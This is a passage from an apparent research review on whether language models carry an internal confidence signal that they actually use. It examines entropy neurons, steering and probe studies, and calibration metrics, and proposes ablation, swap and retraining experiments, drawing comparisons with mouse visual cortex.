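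| Set everything to 0.65 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exchange the two values | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Steering with one vector at one strength resembles lowering every confidence score by 0.1. The scores won't all move by the same amount, because confidence must stay between 0 and 1, but AUROC stays the same as long as the answers keep the same ranking by confidence. So if steering lowers a model's ECE, the vector may control only the model's average confidence, which was too high before steering.

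Mean ablation resembles setting every confidence value to 0.75, so AUROC should fall, but ECE may not change at all. If a perfectly calibrated model gives confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 equally often, replacing both with 0.65 removes all information about which answers are more likely to be correct, yet ECE stays at zero.

Neither result would show that a signal keeps confidence matched to accuracy, because that claim is about how confidence responds when accuracy changes. Suppose the model whose confidence was lowered to 0.8 and 0.5 then answers harder questions and gets 70% and 40% right. If its stated confidence doesn't change, its ECE returns to 0.10. A mechanism that maintained calibration would have lowered confidence without intervention.

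ECE can also improve because accuracy has changed. If an intervention left confidence unchanged but corrected ten wrong answers in each group, ECE would again fall to zero. Steering Gemma's abstention changed both which questions it answered and how many of those it got right, so comparing its calibration before and after steering would mean comparing different sets of questions.

### Entropy neurons

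The best candidates for a built-in calibration mechanism are a few neurons in the last MLP of many language models. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons because increasing their activity changed the entropy of the model's predictions. Their role was puzzling because they have unusually large output weights, which training penalises unless they are useful, yet they seem to add almost nothing to any token's logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

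A model's last step is to multiply the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of the stream by how strongly this matrix reads them, and found that the last dozen or so have almost no influence on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. What they write still lengthens the stream, so the final layer normalisation divides by a larger number and every logit shrinks. If *x* is the rest of the stream, *v* is the direction the neuron writes to, *n* is its activity, and *S* and *S*′ are the divisors without and with the neuron's contribution, then (ignoring the centring step)

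$$\text{logits}=\frac{W_U(x+nv)}{S'}\approx\frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{W_Ux}{S}\qquad\text{because } W_Uv\approx0$$

Here the model's own neurons produce the side effect that can make an ablation look like a change in confidence. In the earlier example, a stream of length 5 and a logit gap of 2.0 gave the favoured answer a probability of 0.88. If a neuron adds an unread part of length 5 at right angles to that stream, the length rises to about 7.07, the gap shrinks to 1.41 and the probability falls to 0.80.

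To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed (loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability). They then repeated the ablation with the divisor fixed at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

$$1-\frac{\text{effect with the divisor fixed}}{\text{total effect}}$$

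Fixing the divisor made a large difference for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and in some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model. Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B also have neurons with the same signature as the entropy neurons.

So entropy neurons change the level of confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also found that the neurons' activity depends on context. They gave GPT-2 small a 100-token passage followed by an exact copy, which lets the model predict the second half almost perfectly. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron was evidently lowering confidence. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity most of the way back to normal.

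It is less clear that these neurons carry information about which predictions are right. Stolfo and colleagues describe the same neuron as a hedge because it makes the loss slightly worse when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. But any flattening of the probabilities does this, even if it is equal on every token. With two options, lowering the favoured one from 0.99 to 0.90 adds about 0.1 to the loss when it is right and subtracts 2.3 when it is wrong. It would be evidence of such information if the neuron were more active on wrong predictions than on right ones with the same initial confidence. The repeated passages don't provide this evidence, since the neuron was more active on the copy, where the model is usually right.

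*INTRYGUE* (2026) confirms the effect on the level in generated answers. Replacing the activity of 30 entropy neurons with its average lowered the entropy of those answers, while the same treatment of 50 random neurons did almost nothing. (In the worked example, averaging left the mean level alone. Entropy doesn't depend on a neuron's activity in a straight line, so here it needn't.)

The neurons seem to do more than regulate confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that when a prompt contradicts what a model has memorised, ablating these neurons makes the model switch between relying on the prompt and relying on its memory more often than ablating random neurons does. Rescaling the logits cannot change which token is most probable, so if the model always picks that token, the neurons must also affect its output in some other way.

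*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further to act as assistants, which often differ in confidence. It finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. This conclusion seems premature because the comparison covered only the weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be more or less active after training.

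### Models without layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should be useless in a model whose divisor never changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor with a fixed average at one point in the network at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement to help it recover. The finished models predicted ordinary web text nearly as well as the originals.

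Baroni and colleagues identified three confidence neurons (their name for entropy neurons) in GPT-2 Medium and confirmed that the same three stood out in the model without normalisation. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its average over 1,000 passages. This raised the loss in the original model, most of all for one neuron, but had no effect in the model without normalisation. Together with the fixed-divisor test, this is strong evidence that the neurons act through normalisation.

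The model without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this rise in ECE is too large to come only from losing the confidence neurons' effect, because removing normalisation also changes the input to every attention module and MLP in the network. The extra training may also have contributed, since ablating the neurons had much less effect in a control model with the same training and its normalisation intact than in the original.

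An increase in the model's general level of confidence would, by itself, also lower entropy and cause overconfidence. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen constant might then correct most of the miscalibration. If it did, the model would have lost the right general level of confidence but no information about particular predictions. This ECE also measures calibration on the next token of web text, which differs from knowing whether an answer to a question is right.

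Calibration changes before the final normalisation too. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, examined several models answering multiple-choice questions and found that late layers adjust confidence after the choice itself has settled. Perturbing a low-dimensional direction in the residual stream improved ECE and shrank the largest gap in any single confidence bin, without harming accuracy. Lowering every confidence by 0.1 in the worked example has the same effects, so the result is good evidence that the direction controls the overall level of confidence but weak evidence that it does anything more.

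### Steering doubt towards measured uncertainty

To improve discrimination by steering, a researcher has to push different questions by different amounts. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this to stop models from wording false answers as firmly as true ones. They measured verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful a model's answers sound to another language model acting as judge, and semantic uncertainty, which is how much the answers differ in meaning. For the latter they sampled several answers to a question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy of the groups:

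$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where *p*_c is the probability of group *c*. If every sampled answer names the same city, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two cities, it is 0.69.

The steering vector was the average state on questions the model answered with the most verbal doubt, minus the average on those it answered with the least. Adding it made answers sound more doubtful and subtracting it made them sound more certain, and a vector from one set of trivia questions worked on two others. To calibrate the wording, Ji and colleagues gave each question *x* its own strength:

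$$\alpha(x)=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{SU}(x)-\mathrm{VU}(x),\;0,\;\alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

SU is semantic uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and VU is verbal uncertainty. Because of the clipping, the method can add doubt but never remove it. It was applied only to answers that a separate detector had flagged as probably false.

The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over the three question sets. A false answer counts as confident if it expresses little doubt. Before steering, all the false answers were confident by this definition.

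| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the fall in confident false answers came from the models giving fewer false answers, mostly because they refused more often. The rest came from hedging. The wording did become more informative about whether an answer was right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in verbal uncertainty between wrong and right answers grew from 0.32 to 0.41, which a uniform increase in doubt would not produce.

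The vector was the same for every question, so that extra information came through the detector and the strength *α*, which Ji and colleagues computed. Semantic uncertainty comes from the model's own answers, but measuring it takes many runs, and the model has no access to the result while it writes a single reply.

Two of their control experiments help separate the effect of the vector from that of the estimate. In one, they kept the detector and the strengths but steered in random directions. In the other, they kept the right direction but replaced both measured uncertainties with values that probes predicted from the question alone. The table gives the percentage of confident false answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

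| Direction | Source of the uncertainty values | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 23.3 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Verbal uncertainty | Measured | 19.0 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| Random | Measured | 20.1 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| Verbal uncertainty | Predicted by probes | 22.3 | 28.5 | 29.7 |

With the same values, the right direction always did better than a random one, so the direction matters. But on TriviaQA and PopQA, random directions with the measured values did better than the right direction with the predicted values, so a good outside estimate helped more on those questions than the supposed uncertainty feature did.

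A model's doubt can also match its semantic uncertainty without matching its accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no semantic uncertainty, so this method would not make it less confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect a base model to be calibrated at the level of meaning if it can tell from a question how its answers will be distributed. The same theory predicts that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. Ji and colleagues steered instruction-tuned models, whose later training may have made semantic uncertainty a worse guide to accuracy.

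### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used accuracy as the target. They argue that models already have the information for a good confidence rating but fail to use it. They had models attempt each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the model's state before it began to answer. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked for a rating without a solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. Yet their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

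Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still make identical predictions, if they read different coordinates of a state that always hold the same number. Perpendicular weights alone therefore don't show that two quantities are separate, an objection Miao and Ungar anticipated. They found that the ten best directions for predicting one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variation in the other, and that the probe for stated confidence kept at least 96% of its performance after they removed the accuracy directions. The separation looks real, though some overlap remained, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between the best-matched combinations.

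They also report that the two directions become opposed (a cosine similarity of −0.63) when a prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to interference from the model's reasoning, but that is doubtful because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the states before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered.

The steering vector came from the model's confidence ratings for the same questions under 11 different instructions, ranging from "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" to no comment at all. For each question, the vector takes the model's average state when it gave high ratings minus its average state when it gave low ones, and then averages these differences across questions. Comparing ratings of the same question isolates stated confidence, because difficulty and topic cancel out. By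 design, the vector therefore contains no information about which questions the model will get right. It works very well for controlling the level of stated confidence. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average rating from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

The calibration came from how the steering strength was chosen for each question. The accuracy probe predicted how often the model would be right, and a correction fitted on other questions adjusted that prediction. Miao and Ungar then steered the model at the strength that, on average, produced a confidence rating equal to the adjusted prediction. The model gave its rating in a separate run from its solution, so the steering could not change its answers.

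ECE on mathematics fell by a factor of about 4 in Llama, 11 in Mistral and 3 in Qwen. But ECE would have fallen to nearly zero if they had simply made each model state its overall accuracy on every question. Their results don't include AUROC, though the Brier score gives an indirect check. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and if *g* is the gap on one question, it splits into two parts:

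$$\overline{g^2}=(\bar g)^2+\operatorname{Var}(g)$$

A uniform shift can remove only the squared average gap from the Brier score. The average gap is never larger than ECE, so a uniform shift cannot lower the Brier score below the original score minus ECE squared. The table shows all values multiplied by 100.

| Model | ECE | Brier score before | Lowest possible with a uniform shift | Brier score after steering |
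|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement in Llama could not have come from any uniform shift of the ratings, so the ratings must have become better matched to individual questions. In Qwen, a well-chosen uniform shift could have produced nearly all of the improvement.

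The experimenters themselves connected expected accuracy to stated confidence by fitting the probe to correctness labels, correcting its scale, and choosing the strength of the intervention. If their diagnosis is right, the models hardly use the accuracy signal when they rate their own confidence, so it is another example of a signal that a probe can read but the model leaves largely unused. This needn't conflict with the findings on Gemma, whose ratings did separate right from wrong answers. Gemma is a larger model and rated trivia answers it had already given, whereas these models rated problems they had not yet tried.

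### Whether the estimate is the model's own

Even a probe trained on a model's own activity may not detect information private to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's states to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. These probes did about as well as probes on the answering model itself in mathematics, and also on factual questions for two of the three models. One reason is that the models succeed or fail together on about three-quarters of questions or more, so a probe can do well by detecting which questions are hard.

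Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and still none for mathematics. Miao and Ungar's steering results come from mathematics, and two of their three models are from families that Ashuach and colleagues also studied. A probe on another model might well have set the steering strengths nearly as accurately. These findings don't extend to signals that form after an answer, such as the one at Gemma's newline, because Ashuach and colleagues probed only the question.

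Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) extended the outside estimate in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They trained a probe to predict the model's error, meaning the correct outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave it, and added the prediction to the output probabilities. In the worked example, such a probe would learn to subtract 0.1. The method improved ECE by more than 15 percentage points, but it corrects the probabilities outside the network and doesn't change the model's internal activity.

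*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* also reports the opposite experiment, ablating 300 internal features one at a time. ECE changed by about 0.01 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that the model has no calibration signal of its own, because single ablations can miss a signal that many features share, and ECE can miss a loss of discrimination. The result does show that we can't infer what the individual features do from the probe's success.

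Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared a fixed steering vector with training on correct answers. They built their vectors from pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other reworded to be clear, because they reasoned that a model should be less sure of its answer when a question has several readings. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: with no restriction, with a penalty on changes to its internal states outside the ambiguity directions, and with the same penalty applied to random directions. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE on open-ended questions.

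| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering with ambiguity vectors | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Steering improved calibration slightly but lowered the answers' overlap with the reference answers (F1) from 0.554 to 0.504. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved over 90% of the best method's improvement without any ambiguity vectors, so most of the improvement came from the labelled answers. The ambiguity directions added some improvement that random directions didn't, but Nikas and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove they represent ambiguity.

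Unlike steering, training leaves the model to match its confidence to its accuracy on each new question. The training labels come from outside, but nobody supplies an estimate for each question afterwards. What the model learns can still be shallow. In the study by Wang and colleagues, rewarding calibration lowered ECE without improving AUROC. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a better result in Llama 3 8B. Before training, the model stated high confidence in many wrong answers, as it did in right ones. After training, it gave some wrong answers low confidence instead, and its confidence had not simply fallen everywhere. A model trained this way is a more promising place than a steered one to look for an internal signal that matches confidence to accuracy, because no experimenter is adjusting its confidence from one question to the next.

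## Experiments that could show an uncertainty signal is used

The experiments on Gemma each tested part of the claim that the model uses an internal confidence signal, with different prompts and outputs. The protocol proposed here could test the parts together, on the same model and questions. Most of its steps come from published experiments, but the equivalence test, the reversed rating scale and the retraining experiment are new, and no published study has run the whole protocol.

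### Choosing the output

The model answers a multiple-choice question, and a newline follows its answer. The researcher then continues the same run in three separate ways, asking for a confidence rating, a choice between committing to the answer and abstaining, or a final answer. Because the newline comes before all three requests, the researcher can make one change to the model's state at the newline and compare the effects on the three outputs.

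The researcher should name the output to be explained in advance, because the outputs can depend on different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence before they knew that they could abstain. Each model then saw its own answer and either committed to it or abstained. Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted the two outcomes and took the difference:

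$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for ratings in ten classes, across four models and two question sets. It was close to zero or negative in most cases for token probabilities.

A positive difference proves little by itself, because if models abstain whenever their rating is low, the rating will predict abstention better than correctness even if it reflects only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness barely better than chance. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

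A model may have a signal that controls abstention without estimating whether the answer is right. To count as confidence, a signal has to change the output and be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### Finding the direction

The researcher needs separate sets of questions for finding the direction, choosing the layer, and running the test. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed a similar rule when studying how language models learn to pick the name that isn't repeated. They selected attention heads on some prompts, ranked them on others, and measured the heads' effects on prompts with new names and sentence templates.

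To match difficulty, the researcher asks each question about 20 times with the options in a different order. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and found that the order changed both its accuracy and its confidence. For each question, the researcher keeps two runs in which the model chose the same answer but gave different confidence ratings. The researcher then subtracts the newline's state in the less confident run from its state in the more confident one, averages the differences over questions, and scales the result to length one to get a direction *d*. The subtraction largely removes the effects of topic, difficulty and answer wording, but not of the chosen option's position, so the researcher has to balance position between the more confident and less confident runs.

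The strength of the signal in a state *h* is then

$$s=\frac{d^{\top}h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *d*ᵀ*h* on ordinary runs. Adding *δσd* to the state raises the signal by *δ* standard deviations.

Both runs in a pair have the same answer, so comparing them can't show whether the signal tracks correctness. The researcher checks this on new questions. The signal could fail this check, since Miao and Ungar found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular. Abstention is a fairer output to test than the ratings, because the researcher used the ratings to help choose *d*.

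### Raising and lowering the signal

The researcher changes the signal by −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, skipping any change that would take it outside the middle 95% of its natural values. If a question's signal is already high, the researcher only reduces it. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly, but the response levelled off well beyond the natural range.

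In neuroscience, Shenoy and Kao (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, between changes that stay within the patterns of activity a circuit normally produces and changes that don't. Most electrical and optical stimulation falls outside those patterns, because staying within them requires controlling individual neurons to the millisecond. Researchers don't face this practical limit in a transformer, but moving its state in a straight line can still take it outside the natural range if the natural states lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight steps with steps that follow the curve. To check for a curve in the states that carry an uncertainty signal, a researcher can average the states at low, medium and high values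 of the signal and see whether the three averages lie roughly on a line.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how much the length of a steering vector matters. They gave models example translations or verb forms with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector to restore the correct task. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state at the chosen layer and every later layer with states from a correct prompt. The vector achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At its natural length, it achieved less than 2% of the reference effect in either model.

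In the same study, three other meaningful vectors of the same length achieved 61–67% of the reference effect in Qwen, more than the intended vector, while a random one achieved only 18%. A comparison with random directions alone would have made the intended vector look specific. The protocol therefore includes both random directions and directions for unrelated variables, such as answer length or whether the question is about sport. All the changes should be equal in magnitude, and some runs should keep the original normalisation divisor.

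### Changing what the signal should do

Shih and colleagues also give an example in which a model used an edited state as expected. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step matched the edited state on 80% and 91% of trials, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match. The model was evidently applying the move to the edited state, because an edit that only pushed it towards one particular output would have had the same effect whatever the move.

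To test a confidence signal, the researcher can vary the instruction that follows the answer. Half the runs ask for the probability that the answer is right, and the other half ask for the probability that it is wrong. Raising a real confidence signal should raise the first rating and lower the second, whereas a vector that merely makes high numbers more likely would raise both. The researcher can also swap the codes for committing and abstaining. Steering may well fail this test. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the labels in their language tasks, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

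### The equivalence test

If the model uses the signal, a steered change should affect its behaviour about as much as a natural change of the same size. Fetsch and colleagues made a similar comparison by expressing the effect of an electrical current as an equivalent amount of visual motion. They couldn't tell how much the current had changed the relevant neural signal, but in a transformer the researcher sets the size of the change exactly.

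Let *m* be the logit for abstaining minus the logit for committing, so that the model abstains when *m* is positive. The researcher fits

$$m_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta_N s_{ij}+\beta_S\delta_{ij}+\gamma^{\top}z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \rho=\frac{\beta_S}{\beta_N}$$

for run *j* of question *i*. Here *s* is the natural signal before steering, *δ* is the amount added, and *z* contains other features of the run, such as the position of the chosen option. Each question has its own constant *α*, so the natural slope *β*_N comes from differences between runs of the same question, in which the model gave the same answer. If steering is equivalent to natural variation, *ρ* is 1.

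In this invented example, the model gives the same answer to one question in all three runs.

| Run | Natural signal | Added signal | Margin *m* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order of the options | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Abstain |
| Second order | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | Commit |
| First order, steered | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | Commit |

A natural rise of one unit lowers the margin by 0.8, and a steered rise of one unit lowers it by 0.7, so *ρ* is 0.88. With thousands of runs, the researcher can calculate a confidence interval by resampling questions and check whether all of it lies between, say, 0.8 and 1.25. Those limits are somewhat arbitrary, and the researcher has to fix them in advance.

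Now suppose adding 20 units of another vector lowers the margin by 4. This would turn almost every abstention into an answer, which most steering studies would count as a success. But the margin falls by only 0.2 per unit, so *ρ* is 0.25. The model normally responds much more strongly than this to whatever varies along with the signal.

The slope has to be estimated from small changes. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, dividing the long vector's effect by 77 gives 0.7%, matching the measured effect of the natural-length vector. In Llama, dividing by 26 gives 3.2%, but the measured effect was only 1.7%. Scaling down from strong steering would therefore have made the natural-length effect in Llama look almost twice as large as it was.

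A ratio between 0 and 1 has at least two explanations. The model may read a direction slightly different from *d*, or it may hold the same signal in several places that vary together in natural runs, while steering changes only one of them. In the second case, steering every copy at once should bring the ratio close to 1. A ratio well above 1 could mean that something opposes the signal in natural runs, or that steering affected the output through an abnormal route. A ratio of 1 is necessary for the claim but doesn't prove it, because errors can cancel.

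The natural slope is the weaker half of the comparison because the natural signal isn't randomly assigned. The order of the options might affect abstention other than through the signal. It might also change the signal too little to measure the slope. In that case, the researcher could replace the model's answer with wrong answers of varying plausibility. Kumaran and colleagues did this in their study of error detection, and Gemma's *d′* rose from 2.57 for the most plausible wrong answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones. This method produces large natural changes in the signal, but the answers are no longer matched.

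Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study provides much of what an equivalence test needs. They found that a 0.1 rise in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. This gives a natural slope, but they could not steer that model. In Gemma, they recorded abstention on the same questions with and without steering. Projecting each unsteered state onto their steering vector would give the natural signal. A good result would still be less convincing than one from the proposed protocol, because they built the vector from the margin between answering and abstaining.

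### Swapping the signal between questions

In a swap, the change in the recipient question's rating should depend on the difference between the donor's and recipient's signals. Suppose ratings naturally rise by 8 points per standard deviation of the signal. If the donor's signal is 1.5 standard deviations above the recipient's, the recipient's rating should rise by about 12 points. If the two signals are equal, the rating should not change.

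The researcher does each swap twice, first with the newline's whole state and then with only the part along *d*. The whole state may also carry the donor's answer, so the researcher asks for a final answer after every swap. Kumaran and colleagues didn't do this, so they couldn't tell whether the model would still give the recipient's answer. If *d* carries confidence, the narrow swap should change the rating and the decision to abstain but leave the recipient's answer the same.

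Some swaps should use a random vector of the same length as the state it replaces, to test whether an effect comes from the inserted information or from destroying the old state. In Dahiya and Blondin's work on the naming task, nearly all of the effect came from destroying the old state. Early in training, Pythia 160M prefers the wrong name, the repeated one. Replacing the state at that name's second mention with one from a matched prompt raised the model's preference for the correct name by 0.95 logits, and replacing it with a random vector raised it by 0.92.

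A narrower swap gave clearer evidence of transfer. It changed only what a chosen group of attention heads read from the repeated name's first mention, replacing it with the other name. The heads' contribution then moved towards that other name. A confidence swap likewise needs to produce an effect that depends on what the donor supplied.

### Ablating one position and then several

Replacing a signal with zero, with its average or with its value on another input can give different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and lists another option, a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible. The protocol replaces the signal's component along *d* with its average, which removes only the differences between questions.

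If the model's confidence ratings depend on the signal, replacing the signal with its average value should lower their AUROC. If the signal also keeps confidence matched to accuracy, the intact model's average rating should fall more on harder questions than the ablated model's.

The next step is to replace the signal with its average at the newline, at the last token of the answer, at both, and at the newline together with its inert neighbour. Suppose this removes 10% of the ratings' dependence on the answer at the newline, 20% at the last token, 85% at both, and 10% at the newline and its neighbour. The joint loss at the newline and last token exceeds the sum of their separate losses by 55 points, while including the inert neighbour adds nothing, so the newline and last token probably hold copies of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in models where two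 neurons carried most of the true-or-false verdict. Weakening both neurons affected later components more than weakening either one, and for small changes the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The researcher then repeats the ablations while freezing what later attention heads take from positions other than the newline at its original value. The rest of the later network stays unfrozen, because freezing all of it would stop anything at the newline from reaching the rating. If the loss from ablating the newline grows from 10% to 60%, the other positions were compensating for the ablation. If it stays near 10%, they already held the information and did not need to change.

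### Three stages in mouse visual cortex

An animal can also learn to do without the silenced tissue, and Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment that uses this to distinguish instructive regions from permissive ones. They trained mice to lick a spout when they saw a striped patch, and measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect it. The researchers could silence neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) with light. In recordings from three mice, brief light cut activity there by 83%, and 40 minutes of continuous light cut it by 76%.

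The experiment had three stages, with one mixed session between consecutive stages. In the first stage, which lasted six daily sessions, the light came on for about two seconds on a third of trials, and the 13 mice needed much more contrast on those trials. For the next six sessions, the light stayed on for the whole session, roughly an hour. The third stage returned to brief silencing. By the last session of continuous light, the mice needed about as much contrast as on the third stage's normal trials, and less than on its silenced trials. The deficit came back on the first day of the third stage, and by the fourth day it was as large as at the end of the first stage.

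Recovery during the second stage has three possible explanations. A downstream area that had merely needed V1's excitation could have adjusted to losing it, as HVC did in the songbirds. The mice could have permanently learned to use another route. Or they could have used another route only while V1 was unavailable. Under the first two explanations, brief silencing should no longer have an effect in the third stage. It did have an effect again, which favours the third explanation. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and is the mice's default source for this task.

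The mice's hit rate in the first fifth of each session of continuous silencing was similar to that at the end of the previous session. This suggests that a downstream area was not adjusting during each long session and readjusting overnight, when V1 was working normally, because each session would then have started badly. A fifth of a session is about 11 minutes, so this comparison could miss a very fast adjustment. But on the first mixed day, the mice did not significantly recover during half a session of continuous silencing, so a fast adjustment would itself have had to develop over days.

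It is less clear how quickly the mice recovered. According to the paper's text, they had returned to normal by the first full day of continuous silencing, but a figure caption gives the opposite results for the same comparisons. The main argument depends on the later comparisons, which are consistent.

### Retraining a transformer under ablation

A direct copy of this design would fail in a transformer. Suppose the researcher ablates the signal on a third of prompts, retrains the model with the ablation always on until its ratings recover, then goes back to ablating a third of prompts. With the weights fixed, the model does the same computation on an ablated prompt as it did at the end of retraining, so the deficit cannot return, whatever role the signal played in the original model. The mice's brains could change again in the third stage, and the informative result was that they went back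 to using V1.

A transformer version therefore needs training in the third stage too:

1. Average the signal on random prompts, with the original weights, and measure the loss.
2. Keep the signal averaged on every prompt and train a small set of added weights until the ratings recover.
3. Restore the signal, train further with it available, and then average it again without more training.

If the deficit returns in the third stage, training has made the model rely on the original signal again, which suggests that the signal is a convenient default. If the deficit doesn't return, we can conclude little, because training with the signal available doesn't push the model to unlearn the alternative. The mice differ here too, because they lost the ability to do the task without V1 even though they still earned water on silenced trials.

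The second stage may be more informative than the third. The researcher can run it once with only constants and gains allowed to change, and once with the added weights allowed to learn new connections. The first version resembles the songbird's HVC neurons adjusting their excitability. If changing only constants and gains restores the ratings, the ablation had mainly put later components out of their working range. If the ratings recover only with new connections, the retrained model probably gets the information from elsewhere. Two control models should get the same training, one with nothing ablated and one with an unrelated direction ablated, because extra training on confidence ratings may improve the ratings regardless of the ablation.

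Recovery after removal is quite likely. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, neurons representing location names were pruned from DistilBERT, a small language model, and after retraining the concept reappeared in other neurons, including some in the middle layers. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that in some networks the damage from removing a component differs by a factor of roughly ten from the damage from training without it, and can be the larger of the two, because the removal also disrupts a normalisation step shared along the sequence. Layer normalisation in a transformer works on each token separately, so that particular cause shouldn't apply.

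A retrained model's dependence on a signal is weak evidence about the original model, because a state's role can change with training. Early in the training of Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia model, disrupting the state at the repeated name's second mention increased the preference for the correct name. By the end of training, the same disruption reduced that preference by 4.1 logits.

For a permissive component, replacing the signal with its average answers most of the question in a single run. Retraining mainly shows whether another source could take over the signal's role.

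### What five hypotheses predict

A *bystander* is a signal that probes can read but the model doesn't use. A *redundant signal* is one the model uses but also holds elsewhere.

| Hypothesis | Steering by a natural amount | Swapping the signal | Averaging it at one position | Averaging it at every position | Pushing it far outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used signal | *ρ* near 1 | Confidence follows the donor | Clear loss | Clear loss | Confidence shifts |
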